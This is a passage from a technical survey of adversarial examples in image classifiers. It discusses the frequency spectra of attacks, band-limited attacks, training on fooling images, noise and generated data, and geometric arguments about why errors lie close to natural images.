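Both accounts of the vulnerability suggest that attacks should concentrate in fine detail, where photographs have little power. This is because leftover weights last longest there and faint signals receive the largest weights. The idea became popular when blurring and JPEG compression, which remove fine detail, had early success as defences.

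People who call adversarial perturbations high-frequency may mean that attacks put much of their power into high frequencies when free to use any frequency, that attacks cannot succeed without high frequencies, or that a network would become robust if it stopped relying on fine detail. These three claims need separate tests, because an attack may favour high frequencies when it can use them and still succeed without them.

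### The spectrum of an unrestricted attack

The simplest test is to subtract the clean image from the attacked one and compute the power spectrum of the difference. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on every test image and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. For a normally trained network, the power was spread evenly over all frequencies. Such perturbations are high-frequency only by comparison with photographs, whose power falls steeply as frequency rises. For an adversarially trained network, the power was concentrated at low frequencies, much as it is in photographs.

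An even spectrum can still look strongly high-frequency if researchers add up its power over each doubling of frequency, because each doubling contains four times as many waves as the one before. If we count waves of up to 112 cycles per image in a photograph 224 pixels wide, an even spectrum has 75% of its power between 56 and 112 cycles and only 0.1% below 3.5 cycles.

Some of the high-frequency power also comes from the attack algorithm. Under a maximum-norm budget, each step keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. If the gradient is a smooth sine wave, its sign is a square wave, which has 19% of its power at higher odd multiples of the original frequency. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their own maximum-norm attacks in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They also measured gradients under a Euclidean budget, which doesn't require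 the sign step, and saw no difference in behaviour.

A linear classifier shows what else determines the spectrum. Under a Euclidean budget, the most effective perturbation is parallel to the weights, so its power at each frequency is proportional to the squared weight there. On the small-signal account, that weight is μ/σ², the wave's class average divided by its variance. Suppose σ² falls as 1/f² and μ falls as 1/fᵃ. The weight then varies as

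w(f) ∝ f^(2−a).

If a is 1, the weight at 16 cycles is four times the weight at 4 cycles. If a is 2, the two weights are equal, and if a is 3, the weight at 16 cycles is a quarter as large. Whether attacks are high-frequency therefore depends on how quickly the differences between classes fade in finer detail, as well as on the falling power spectrum. The even spectrum that Yin and colleagues found would correspond to a = 2. Each wave would then contribute evidence about the label in proportion to μ²/σ², or 1/f², and since the number of waves in each doubling of frequency grows as f², every doubling would be equally informative.

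Fine detail in photographs contains a lot of information about their labels. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. The networks exceeded 50% accuracy on images with only high frequencies, which look almost blank unless their contrast is increased, and 30% on images with only low frequencies, which look like blobs of colour.

### Differences between datasets and architectures

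If the spectrum of an attack depends on which frequencies carry the label information, it should vary between datasets, and Maiya and colleagues found that it does. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves, to analyse how strongly each frequency in the perturbation affects the network's highest score. The effect was concentrated at high frequencies in normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, but at low and middle frequencies in ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks, even without adversarial training. Two convolutional architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, showed the same pattern.

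Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on images with some frequencies deleted. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet, while deleting most of the highest quarter noticeably reduced accuracy only on CIFAR-10. So the attacks used high frequencies on CIFAR-10, where the networks needed them to classify clean images.

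This pattern fits the small-signal account better than the ignored-direction account. Full-sized ImageNet photographs have far more fine-detail directions with very little variance than CIFAR-10 images, so leftover weights should make ImageNet attacks at least as high-frequency as CIFAR-10 attacks. But Maiya and colleagues trained these networks with an L2 penalty, and leftover weights could matter more without one.

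Maiya and colleagues conclude that the difference lies in the datasets rather than in image size. Image size could matter because the finest horizontal wave in a CIFAR-10 image has 16 cycles across its width, compared with 112 in a 224-pixel photograph, so "high-frequency" refers to much coarser parts of an object in CIFAR-10. To test this explanation, they shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet photographs and retrained the networks, and they report similar behaviour.

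*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks were sensitive to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, whereas Tiny ImageNet networks were much more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. The paper attributes the perturbations' spectrum to both the dataset and the network's frequency bias. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the pixels. They found that it depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

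Convolution is one possible source of the bias. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024), which reviews the conflicting findings, cites work from 2020 by Caro and colleagues, who proposed that convolution biases networks towards high frequencies. The arithmetic of small filters makes this plausible. Take a filter that blurs a row of pixels by averaging three neighbours with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. It multiplies a wave with f cycles across 224 pixels by

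¼e^(−iθ) + ½ + ¼e^(iθ) = cos²(θ/2), θ = 2πf/224.

The filter's response is 0.98 at 10 cycles and 0.5 at 56 cycles. Even a filter meant to remove fine detail lets much of it through, because a filter only a few pixels wide can't respond to just a narrow range of frequencies. This is a tendency, not a strict limit, since stacked layers act like wider filters. This broad response also complicates the ignored-direction account, because training that adjusts the three weights to fit coarse detail also changes the filter's response to fine detail.

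If convolution contributes to the bias, networks without it should have different weaknesses. Vision transformers mostly do without convolution, because they divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional networks with the transformers ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B. They attacked test images with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, then removed all frequencies above a cutoff and raised the cutoff step by step.

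For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy at the lowest filter cutoffs was nearly the same on clean and attacked images. As the cutoff increased, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40%, then fell to 0% once the filter let all frequencies through. Transformers already showed a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between clean and attacked images at low frequencies, so they were more vulnerable there than the convolutional networks. Their accuracy also fell to 0% with all frequencies present.

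The small gap at low cutoffs is weak evidence, though. Heavy blurring also lowers accuracy on clean images, so the gap would be small whatever frequencies the perturbation contained. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by combining the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of its clean original, and vice versa, so that every test image had a full spectrum. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image's middle and high frequencies caused most of the drop in accuracy for a standard ResNet-18, while its low and middle frequencies caused most of the drop for an adversarially trained one.

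Results on ImageNet seem to conflict. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the power of perturbations rose towards high frequencies on 224-pixel ImageNet photographs, whereas Maiya and colleagues had found that low and middle frequencies mattered most. Much of this disagreement may come from how the two groups measure frequency. Shao and colleagues add up power over all orientations, which makes even a flat spectrum rise towards high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues number frequencies from 0 to 63, as in the 8 × 8 pixel blocks of JPEG compression, and call the lower half low. A horizontal wave with 56 cycles across a 224-pixel photograph, or two cycles per block, is low on their scale but at the bottom of Shao and colleagues' highest band.

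### Attacks confined to a frequency band

An attack that prefers high frequencies may not need them. One way to check is to add a single wave to an image and record how often the network errs. Yin and colleagues did this for each frequency and orientation in turn:

x′ = x + r·v·U,

where U is a wave of length 1, v sets its strength and r is randomly +1 or −1. Plotting the error rate for every wave gives a map of the network's sensitivity. With waves of length 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet, normally trained networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves of this strength reduced accuracy to below 30%.

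These waves are large, since a length of 4 spread over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by an average of at least 18/255, compared with the usual maximum of 8/255. But the map also understates what an attacker can do, because each test uses a single wave with a random sign. Combining 100 equally effective waves with the right signs changes a linear score ten times as much as a single wave of the same total length. Frequencies that look fairly safe on the map may therefore still be vulnerable.

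A direct test restricts the attack itself. In the Euclidean version that Maiya and colleagues used, each step transforms the gradient g into frequencies, deletes those outside the chosen band with a mask M, and transforms the result back:

δ = α · D⁻¹(M ⊙ D(g)) / ‖M ⊙ D(g)‖.

D is the cosine transform, ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one, and α is the length of the step.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, showed that attacks can succeed by changing low frequencies alone. The low frequencies themselves could help the attack, but so could having fewer directions to search, whichever frequencies remain. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated these explanations by varying which frequencies the attack could use, on targets that included the leading defences from a 2017 competition. The restriction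 helped only when it kept the low frequencies, both when the attacker had full access to the network and when the attack had to transfer from another network.

Sharma and colleagues found that people could see the low-frequency perturbations at the competition's limit of 16/255 per pixel. The object can still be recognisable after a visible change, but people can notice such an attack more easily than the original definition suggests. Maiya and colleagues used a limit of 4/255 on the larger datasets and report that low-frequency perturbations of ImageNet and TinyImageNet photographs were imperceptible.

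Low-frequency attacks are also possible on models that answer questions about images. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B on 400 multiple-choice questions, changing each pixel by at most 8/255.

| Frequencies available to the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 81.25% |
| Low only | 79.00% |
| High only | 82.25% |

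With 400 questions, the sampling error on each rate is about two percentage points, so these results don't show that either band is more effective. They cover only one small model, but they show that an attacker can fool it without changing fine detail.

Wani and colleagues also tested random noise and report that it changed about half the answers, whether the noise was low-frequency, high-frequency or unrestricted. This is surprisingly high, given that rotating the image changed 12% of the same model's answers and text overlays that proposed an answer changed 19%. The attack results are easier to interpret, because attacks search for changes that cause errors.

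A rough calculation shows why losing most frequencies may hinder an attacker so little. Suppose a network is equally sensitive to every wave and an attack may use only the lowest quarter of frequencies in each direction. The attack then has one-sixteenth of the waves and needs about four times the Euclidean length to change a linear score by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's unrestricted attack typically needed a length of about 0.17, and a limit of 8/255 per value allows up to 1.7, so an attack four times as long would still fit. Networks can therefore be vulnerable at low frequencies without being especially sensitive to them.

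### Does ignoring fine detail make a network robust?

Since attacks can succeed at low frequencies, filtering out high frequencies shouldn't be enough to protect a network. Yin and colleagues argue that this is why JPEG compression and similar defences fail against attackers who adapt to them. The same problem limits Chen and colleagues' finding that filtering raised accuracy to about 40%. They filtered the images after the attack, so the attacker couldn't move the perturbation into the remaining frequencies. Testing their suggestion that filtering can effectively reduce vulnerability would require an adaptive attack.

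Adversarially trained networks tend to rely more on low frequencies. Yin and colleagues' sensitivity maps for CIFAR-10 show a large improvement in robustness at high frequencies and a slight loss at the very lowest, and training with random noise has a similar effect. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites work in which adversarial training protected networks mainly against high-frequency changes and left them more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, however, Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robustness across the frequency spectrum.

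Sharma and colleagues found that the competition defences based on adversarial training were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended networks. The defences' apparent robustness depended on attackers using high frequencies. This result is less encouraging than Maiya and colleagues', perhaps partly because the competition allowed four times as large a change per pixel.

Maiya and colleagues varied the frequencies used in adversarial training by computing separate low- and high-frequency perturbations and combining them with weights λ and 1 − λ. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, giving more weight to low frequencies increased robustness and lowered accuracy on clean images. But on ImageNet, robustness dropped sharply at λ = 0.9, and on CIFAR-10 it first rose and then fell steeply as λ increased. Training therefore also has to cover the higher frequencies that the network still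 uses.

None of this establishes whether relying on low frequencies causes robustness or merely accompanies it. Shao and colleagues tested this with neural guidance, which trains a network to classify photographs while matching its next-to-last layer to recordings of human brain activity. In earlier work, guidance from areas later in the brain's visual pathway had produced more robust networks. One possible explanation was that guidance made networks use coarser detail. Another was that it made them rely on the "human channel", a narrow middle band between 28 and 56 cycles per image that evidence suggests people mainly use to recognise objects.

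They first measured how the power in each network's successful perturbations was distributed across frequencies, comparing seven guided networks and three controls with an ordinary baseline. Networks whose perturbations had a larger share of their power in the human channel were also more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for those between 56 and 112. These correlations are strong, but they come from only ten networks, and the shares in different bands are not independent, because a larger share in one band leaves less for the others.

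Shao and colleagues then trained new ResNet-18 networks to rely on particular frequency bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept the phases of the waves in the chosen band and scrambled the phases elsewhere. This left each image's power spectrum unchanged. They trained five networks for each condition and attacked them on 2,500 photographs, with the maximum change to each pixel ranging from 1/255 to 7/255.

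| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness in guided networks | Robustness after training networks to rely on the band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | Similar to the baseline or slightly higher |
| 28–56 | 0.98 | Lower, especially with stronger training |
| Both | – | Lower |

Networks thus became less robust when they learned to rely on the band with the almost perfect correlation. The perturbation spectra confirmed that training had shifted the networks towards the intended bands. Scrambling only the human channel also reduced robustness, but less than scrambling only the lowest frequencies did.

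Relying on low frequencies may still make networks slightly more robust. Networks trained to do so came to rely on them much more than the guided networks did, but gained much less robustness. Even this gain is uncertain, because Shao and colleagues call it slight in their results but say in their methods that all the frequency-trained networks were equal to or below the baseline. When they biased networks by filtering the training images instead of scrambling phases, they found no advantage.

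The experiment does not show whether building the preference into the architecture would work better. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work in which a fixed blurring layer at the input improved robustness. Such a layer also changes the gradients the attacker uses, so it is hard to tell whether the network became more robust or the attack became less effective.

Shao and colleagues suggest that changing the training frequencies influences which part of the spectrum a network uses, but not what it extracts there. Yin and colleagues' experiment with natural corruptions supports this distinction. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

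## Does changing the training images change the vulnerability?

If a network is insensitive to the regularities of photographs because it was never trained on images that lack them, adding such images to the training data should make it more sensitive. If those images have their own label, the regularities help predict the label, so training should teach the network to detect them.

### A class for fooling images

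Nguyen and colleagues tested this by evolving regular patterns that fooled a network and adding them to the training set as a new class. They then trained a second network on the enlarged dataset and evolved new patterns to fool it.

On MNIST they continued until they had fifteen networks, the first trained on digits alone. The second was also trained on 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there are of each digit, and each later network got 1,000 more. The median confidence in newly evolved images was 99.99% for the first network and 99.15% for the fifteenth. It dropped to 72.5% for the fourth and 76.1% for the seventh, but both times it was back above 97% for the next network.

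The networks did learn to recognise earlier fooling images. The reported error rates imply that the fifteenth network mislabelled only about 2 of the 2,300 held-out fooling images from earlier rounds, but evolution could still produce new images that fooled it.

Retraining worked better on ImageNet than on handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 evolved patterns as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has, and retrained AlexNet once. Its median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and its error rate on photographs stayed at 42.6%. They suspect the two datasets differed because evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. Retraining with fewer patterns did not prevent fooling.

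To find out what the retrained network had learned, the researchers showed it 70 recognisable patterns that PicBreeder users had bred with the same kind of generator. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had never seen patterns like them. The original network's top label for such pictures had often been related to the name the breeder chose. So the retrained network was rejecting pictures that people can recognise, apparently because of the generator that produced them.

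The retrained network may therefore have learned one generator's style. The generator computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, so its images probably lack the grain and irregular texture that a camera records. One such cue could separate the new class from all the photographs. To fool the network, evolution would then have to produce a pattern without that cue, and this generator may be unable to do so. Nguyen and colleagues report no attack on the retrained network with evolved static, which doesn't share the style, or with gradients. The median may also be low because the search was weak, since evolution had already been poor at finding static that fooled the original AlexNet.

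The ImageNet result supports part of the blindness argument, since the network learned to detect a kind of unnaturalness once that helped it predict a label. But the result doesn't show that the network learned what photographs have in common.

### Training with noise

Random noise is a simpler source of negative examples. In *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, Fan and Yezzi (2018) added an eleventh class, for noise, to a CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained the classifier on twelve subsets of the photographs, each with and without five noise images per photograph. The noise class raised accuracy on ordinary test photographs for eleven of the twelve subsets. The gains were between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points for the largest subsets and reached 4.7 points for a smaller one. On average, the classifier put no more than about 5 in 10,000 test photographs in the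 noise class.

Fan and Yezzi did not test these networks on fooling images or adversarial examples. They did report a gain in robustness from a different change, removing training photographs that the network consistently misclassified. After 50 passes through the data, this raised accuracy under attack from 39.0% to 48.5% when each pixel value could change by up to 0.01. When values could change by 0.3, accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing.

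A calculation suggests that adding a class of noise images to the training set would do little against adversarial examples. For noise with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels is 1/6, or about 0.167. For a photograph whose pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a neighbour correlation of 0.9, the average is 2 × 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.0125. The network could separate noise from photographs with any threshold between these values, without learning anything else about them. An attack that changes every pixel by up to 8/255 can raise the photograph's value to about 0.03 at most, still far below the value for noise.

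Outlier exposure is a related method that needs no extra class. It adds images that belong to none of the K classes and penalises confident answers to them:

L = average over photographs of ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · average over outliers of −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x).

The second term is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K, so the method addresses fooling images. Lowering confidence doesn't correct the error on an adversarial example made from a lion photograph, because the network should still confidently classify that image as a lion. The method also doesn't protect against every fooling image, because Hein and colleagues' theorem about high confidence far from the training data still applies to ReLU networks trained this way.

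Researchers can also add noise to photographs and keep the original labels. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained networks on such images in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For the strongest version, they chose the noise's standard deviation at random between 0 and 0.4. Training with noise moderately improved robustness to adversarial perturbations, though less than adversarial training did. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found almost no benefit on handwritten digits.

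The partial improvement from noise fits the small-signal account better than the idea that leftover random weights are the main problem. At these strengths, noise adds an average variance of 0.4²/3, or about 0.053, in every direction. In the linear classifier trained with a step size of 0.1, a leftover weight then shrinks by about 0.53% per step, and less than 0.5% of it remains after 1,000 steps. The calculation is only a rough guide to deep networks, but it suggests that noise should nearly eliminate leftover weights. If those weights were the main problem, noise should have helped more than it did.

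### Why negative examples cannot cover image space

Ford and colleagues also explain why a network that sometimes errs in noise must have adversarial examples nearby. Suppose a linear classifier with weight vector w gives a photograph a score of s. Noise with standard deviation σ shifts this score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the classifier mislabels a share μ = Φ(−s/(σ‖w‖)) of the noisy copies, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The decision boundary is at a distance of d = s/‖w‖. Together these give

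d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If the classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 from the original, or 24 times as far. Ford and colleagues found that the neural networks they measured came close to this relationship between error rate and distance for most test images. The relationship holds whether the weights are leftover or learned, so it is not evidence for either account over the other.

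By the same formula, random noise rarely reveals a nearby error. If the boundary is 0.5 away, only one noisy copy in about 3.5 million crosses it at σ = 0.1. If it is 1 away, only one in about 10²³ does. An attacker who follows the gradient of a linear classifier reaches the boundary in a single step. Stronger noise crosses the boundary more often, but it also hides more of the picture. At σ = 0.4, 0.6% of noisy copies cross a boundary that is 1 away. A network can also learn to handle noisy versions of its training photographs and still do worse on new ones. At σ = 0.15, one of Ford and colleagues' networks got 99.9% of noisy training images right but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

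Covering all of image space is far harder. Suppose each negative example taught a network the right response to every image within a Euclidean distance of 1.7, about the length of the largest perturbation allowed by the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per value. A ball of that radius in 3,072 dimensions has so little volume that covering the space of possible images would take more than 10^2,700 examples.

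Networks generalise, so they don't need a separate example for every small region. But training favours whatever cue most easily separates the negative examples from photographs, such as the roughness of static, so the network may still accept unnatural images that lack this cue. Adding a second kind of negative example can teach it a second cue, but doesn't guarantee that it will reject a third kind.

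### Altering the statistics of the photographs

Researchers can also change the statistics of the training photographs while keeping their labels. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, suspected that networks succeed on test photographs partly because these share superficial regularities with the training photographs. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10 in which people can still recognise the objects. The low-pass version keeps waves of up to 11 cycles per image, about 37% of all waves. The other version deletes a random 10% of waves, using the same selection for every image. Jo and Bengio trained 200-layer networks on each version and tested them on all three:

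| Training images | Error on originals | Error on low-pass images | Error with random waves deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random waves deleted | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on the originals makes over four times as many errors when fine detail is missing, so it must use that detail. Yet the network trained without fine detail does almost as well on the originals. Coarser detail therefore seems able to replace most of what CIFAR-10 networks learn from fine detail. Reducing the depth to 92 layers made little difference. The pattern was similar on the house numbers in SVHN, but the largest gap between test sets was about 8 percentage points, compared with 28 on CIFAR-10.

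Training on all three versions reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 to about 2 points. Jo and Bengio doubt that this teaches the network more abstract concepts. They think the network probably learns superficial robustness to these particular changes, and that a different kind of change might produce a new gap. They did not attack any of the networks, so their results show which statistics the networks rely on but not whether training on varied statistics protects against adversarial examples.

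In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured vulnerability by restricting an attack to one narrow frequency band at a time and searching for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. The length of this perturbation is the margin in that band. For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. For CIFAR-10, they were more even across frequencies.

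This pattern might come from the data or from the way convolutional networks process images. To separate the two, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of the frequencies in every image, so that broad shading became fine grain and vice versa. The reversal loses no information and preserves Euclidean distances. When they trained networks on the reversed images, the margins on MNIST and ImageNet reversed too, with small margins now at high frequencies. The effect was less obvious on CIFAR-10, where the margins had already been fairly even across frequencies.

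The vulnerable directions therefore depend mostly on the training data. The new margins did not exactly mirror the old ones, so the architecture may also have some influence. The result counts against the ignored-direction account as an explanation of these networks' main weakness. That account predicts the greatest sensitivity where images vary least, but the ImageNet networks were most sensitive at low frequencies, where photographs vary most. The small-signal account is consistent with this if the differences between classes shrink quickly enough at higher frequencies.

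In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues created directions that really were empty. They kept only the lowest quarter of the frequency components in the CIFAR-10 training images, which left 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions with no variation. A network trained on these images had much larger margins at high frequencies than one trained on the originals, and it still classified 89.7% of test images correctly. A network already trained on the originals also lost its sensitivity to high frequencies after a few more epochs of training on the filtered images.

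A linear classifier without regularisation could not have lost it, because training never changes its weights along empty directions. Convolution probably explains part of the difference, because adjusting a small filter for coarse detail also changes its response to fine detail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that no high-frequency perturbation could change the answer of a network trained on the filtered images, but measurements in separate bands can't establish this. In a linear classifier, margins m₁, m₂, … in perpendicular bands combine into an overall margin of

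M = 1/√(Σⱼ 1/mⱼ²).

A hundred bands with a margin of 5 each would have a combined margin of only 0.5. Some sensitivity could therefore remain if it is spread thinly over many bands.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training also adds altered images, but it uses an attack to choose them. In its usual form, it looks for network parameters θ that solve

min_θ Σᵢ max ℓ(f_θ(x′), yᵢ), with x′ ranging over all images within ε of xᵢ.

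The inner maximum is the most damaging change to photograph xᵢ within the budget. Training approximates it with a short attack on the current network, usually of ten steps. The resulting examples violate photographic statistics in exactly the ways that currently cause errors, whereas most random negative examples vary in directions to which the network barely responds. Training therefore doesn't have to cover the whole space, but it protects the network only near photographs.

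Adversarial training can change a network's margins in directions beyond those of the attacks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that when networks were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, the perturbations lay mainly at low frequencies, but the margins grew most at high frequencies. They suggest that small shifts in the training images can hide some features from the network and so change which others it uses. In a synthetic dataset, for example, two classes alternated in stripes along one direction and were separated by a small gap along another. When the gap was very small, networks relied on the stripes and almost ignored the gap. Once the gap passed a certain size, they abruptly switched to using it. Changing the random seed did not affect this result, as it might have if weights left over from initialization had determined which feature the networks used.

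Training on a few adversarial examples does not fix the whole network. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 training photographs with adversarial versions and continued training, the decision boundary moved much further from those 100 photographs in the direction of the original perturbations. The boundary moved much less near 1,000 photographs they had left unchanged.

Adversarial training benefits from many different photographs. With too few, robustness on test images declines while the training loss continues to fall, a problem called robust overfitting. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe images generated by diffusion models as arguably the most effective remedy so far. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can generate new ones by starting from pure noise. In the standard recipe,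 it learns only from the photographs in the original dataset. Because the generated images imitate photographs, the unnatural examples in training still come from the attacks, which now have more images to start from.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images while adversarially training a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They drew on 50 million generated images and tested the network with a 40-step attack of up to 8/255 per value:

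| Share of generated images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Training on generated images raised accuracy under attack by almost 17 percentage points, and real photographs were barely necessary once there were enough generated ones. Part of this gain is probably due to the choice of network, because transformers easily overfit small datasets.

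Wu and colleagues trained a larger transformer for longer and reached some of the highest robust accuracies published for these datasets. When attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at the same budget, the network classified 74.97% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.76% of clean ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it classified 44.07% of attacked images and 82.45% of clean ones correctly. The robust accuracies were 3.9 and 1.4 percentage points above those of the networks that then led RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The network still misclassified a quarter of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and more than half of the attacked CIFAR-100 images.

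Leftover weights don't easily explain why extra photographs help. In a linear classifier, a leftover weight affects every photograph in the same way, so attacks on a modest number of photographs should correct it. The small-signal account explains the benefit better. To become robust, a network has to replace faint features with ones that survive an attack, and it may need many examples to learn these well. But the account also implies that robust networks should be less accurate on clean images, and with generated images this loss almost disappeared on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network in Ford and colleagues' study got about 95% of clean images right, roughly the same as Wu and colleagues' best robust network. Given enough training images, faint features may be less necessary than the worked example suggested.

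Huang and colleagues found a second way to use diffusion models. They trained classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal responses to each image, in addition to the usual adversarial training, and report consistent gains in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A linear classifier that used these responses without adversarial training withstood small perturbations better than a standard network, but was not competitive with adversarially trained networks.

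Robustness to small perturbations does not extend to every change in image statistics. When Ford and colleagues severely reduced the contrast of CIFAR-10 images, their ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and their adversarially trained one 55.3%. Networks trained on noisy photographs also did much worse than ordinary ones at low contrast, probably because low contrast shrinks all the differences between pixels, and both kinds of training teach a network to disregard small differences.

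## Are there adversarial examples among natural images?

Ordinary attacks are not required to stay within the region that photographs occupy, and that may be the only reason they leave it. If leaving the region causes the error, an attacker restricted to it should find few errors close to correctly classified images. Testing this requires a rule for deciding which images are inside the region. No such rule exists for photographs, so the cleanest experiments use artificial data.

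### Two spheres with a known distribution

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. All points on a sphere are equally likely, so none is more natural than another. After training on 50 million random points, a ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones.

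Gilmer and colleagues attacked this network by gradient ascent, rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its sphere, and still found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors can't be explained by unnatural inputs, because they are exactly as probable as the points around them, or by directions in which the training data doesn't vary, because the training points vary in all 500 dimensions.

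A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. It rotates the input to get coordinates zᵢ and assigns a point to the inner sphere if

Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ² < 1,

where the αᵢ are learned. It is right everywhere only if every αᵢ is between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Suppose instead that half of them are 1.1 and half are 0.5, so that all 500 are wrong. For a random point on the inner sphere the sum is close to 0.8, because the two kinds of mistake cancel, and the network misclassifies fewer than one random point in 10³⁰ on either sphere. But a point on the inner sphere that lies along an axis with α = 1.1 has a sum of 1.1, and the network gets it wrong. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, most of its coefficients ended up outside the correct range, and it still made no errors on 20 million random points. With an unlimited supply of new training points, all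 the coefficients were correct.

They also proved that a small error rate forces errors to be close. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10. Doubling this distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The networks they trained came close to the limit, whatever their architecture.

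Photographs, however, don't vary equally in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated the difference with MNIST digits, using two imaginary sets of errors that each lie beyond a flat surface:

| Errors on MNIST | Share of digits | Average distance to nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, along the most variable direction | 1% | 6.59 |
| Imaginary, along a low-variance direction | 0.01% | 0.084 |
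| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |

Given the geometry of the digits, a classifier about as accurate as the real network could be far more robust. Errors along a low-variance direction can be a hundred times rarer than errors along a high-variance one and still lie almost 80 times closer. Low-variance directions can therefore contribute a lot to close errors, although the spheres show that close errors can also occur without them.

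Even on the spheres, close errors are avoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on the distances between points gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest number of examples. Two random points are typically about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 1.84 if both are on the outer one, and 1.64 if there is one on each. Linking all points less than 1.5 apart would link almost only points on the inner sphere. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews later theorems. Some show that adversarial examples are inevitable, even for perfect classifiers, if the data spread over a hypercube without concentrating anywhere. Another shows that they are avoidable if each class is concentrated enough, which probably describes photographs better.

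### Attacks along the manifold

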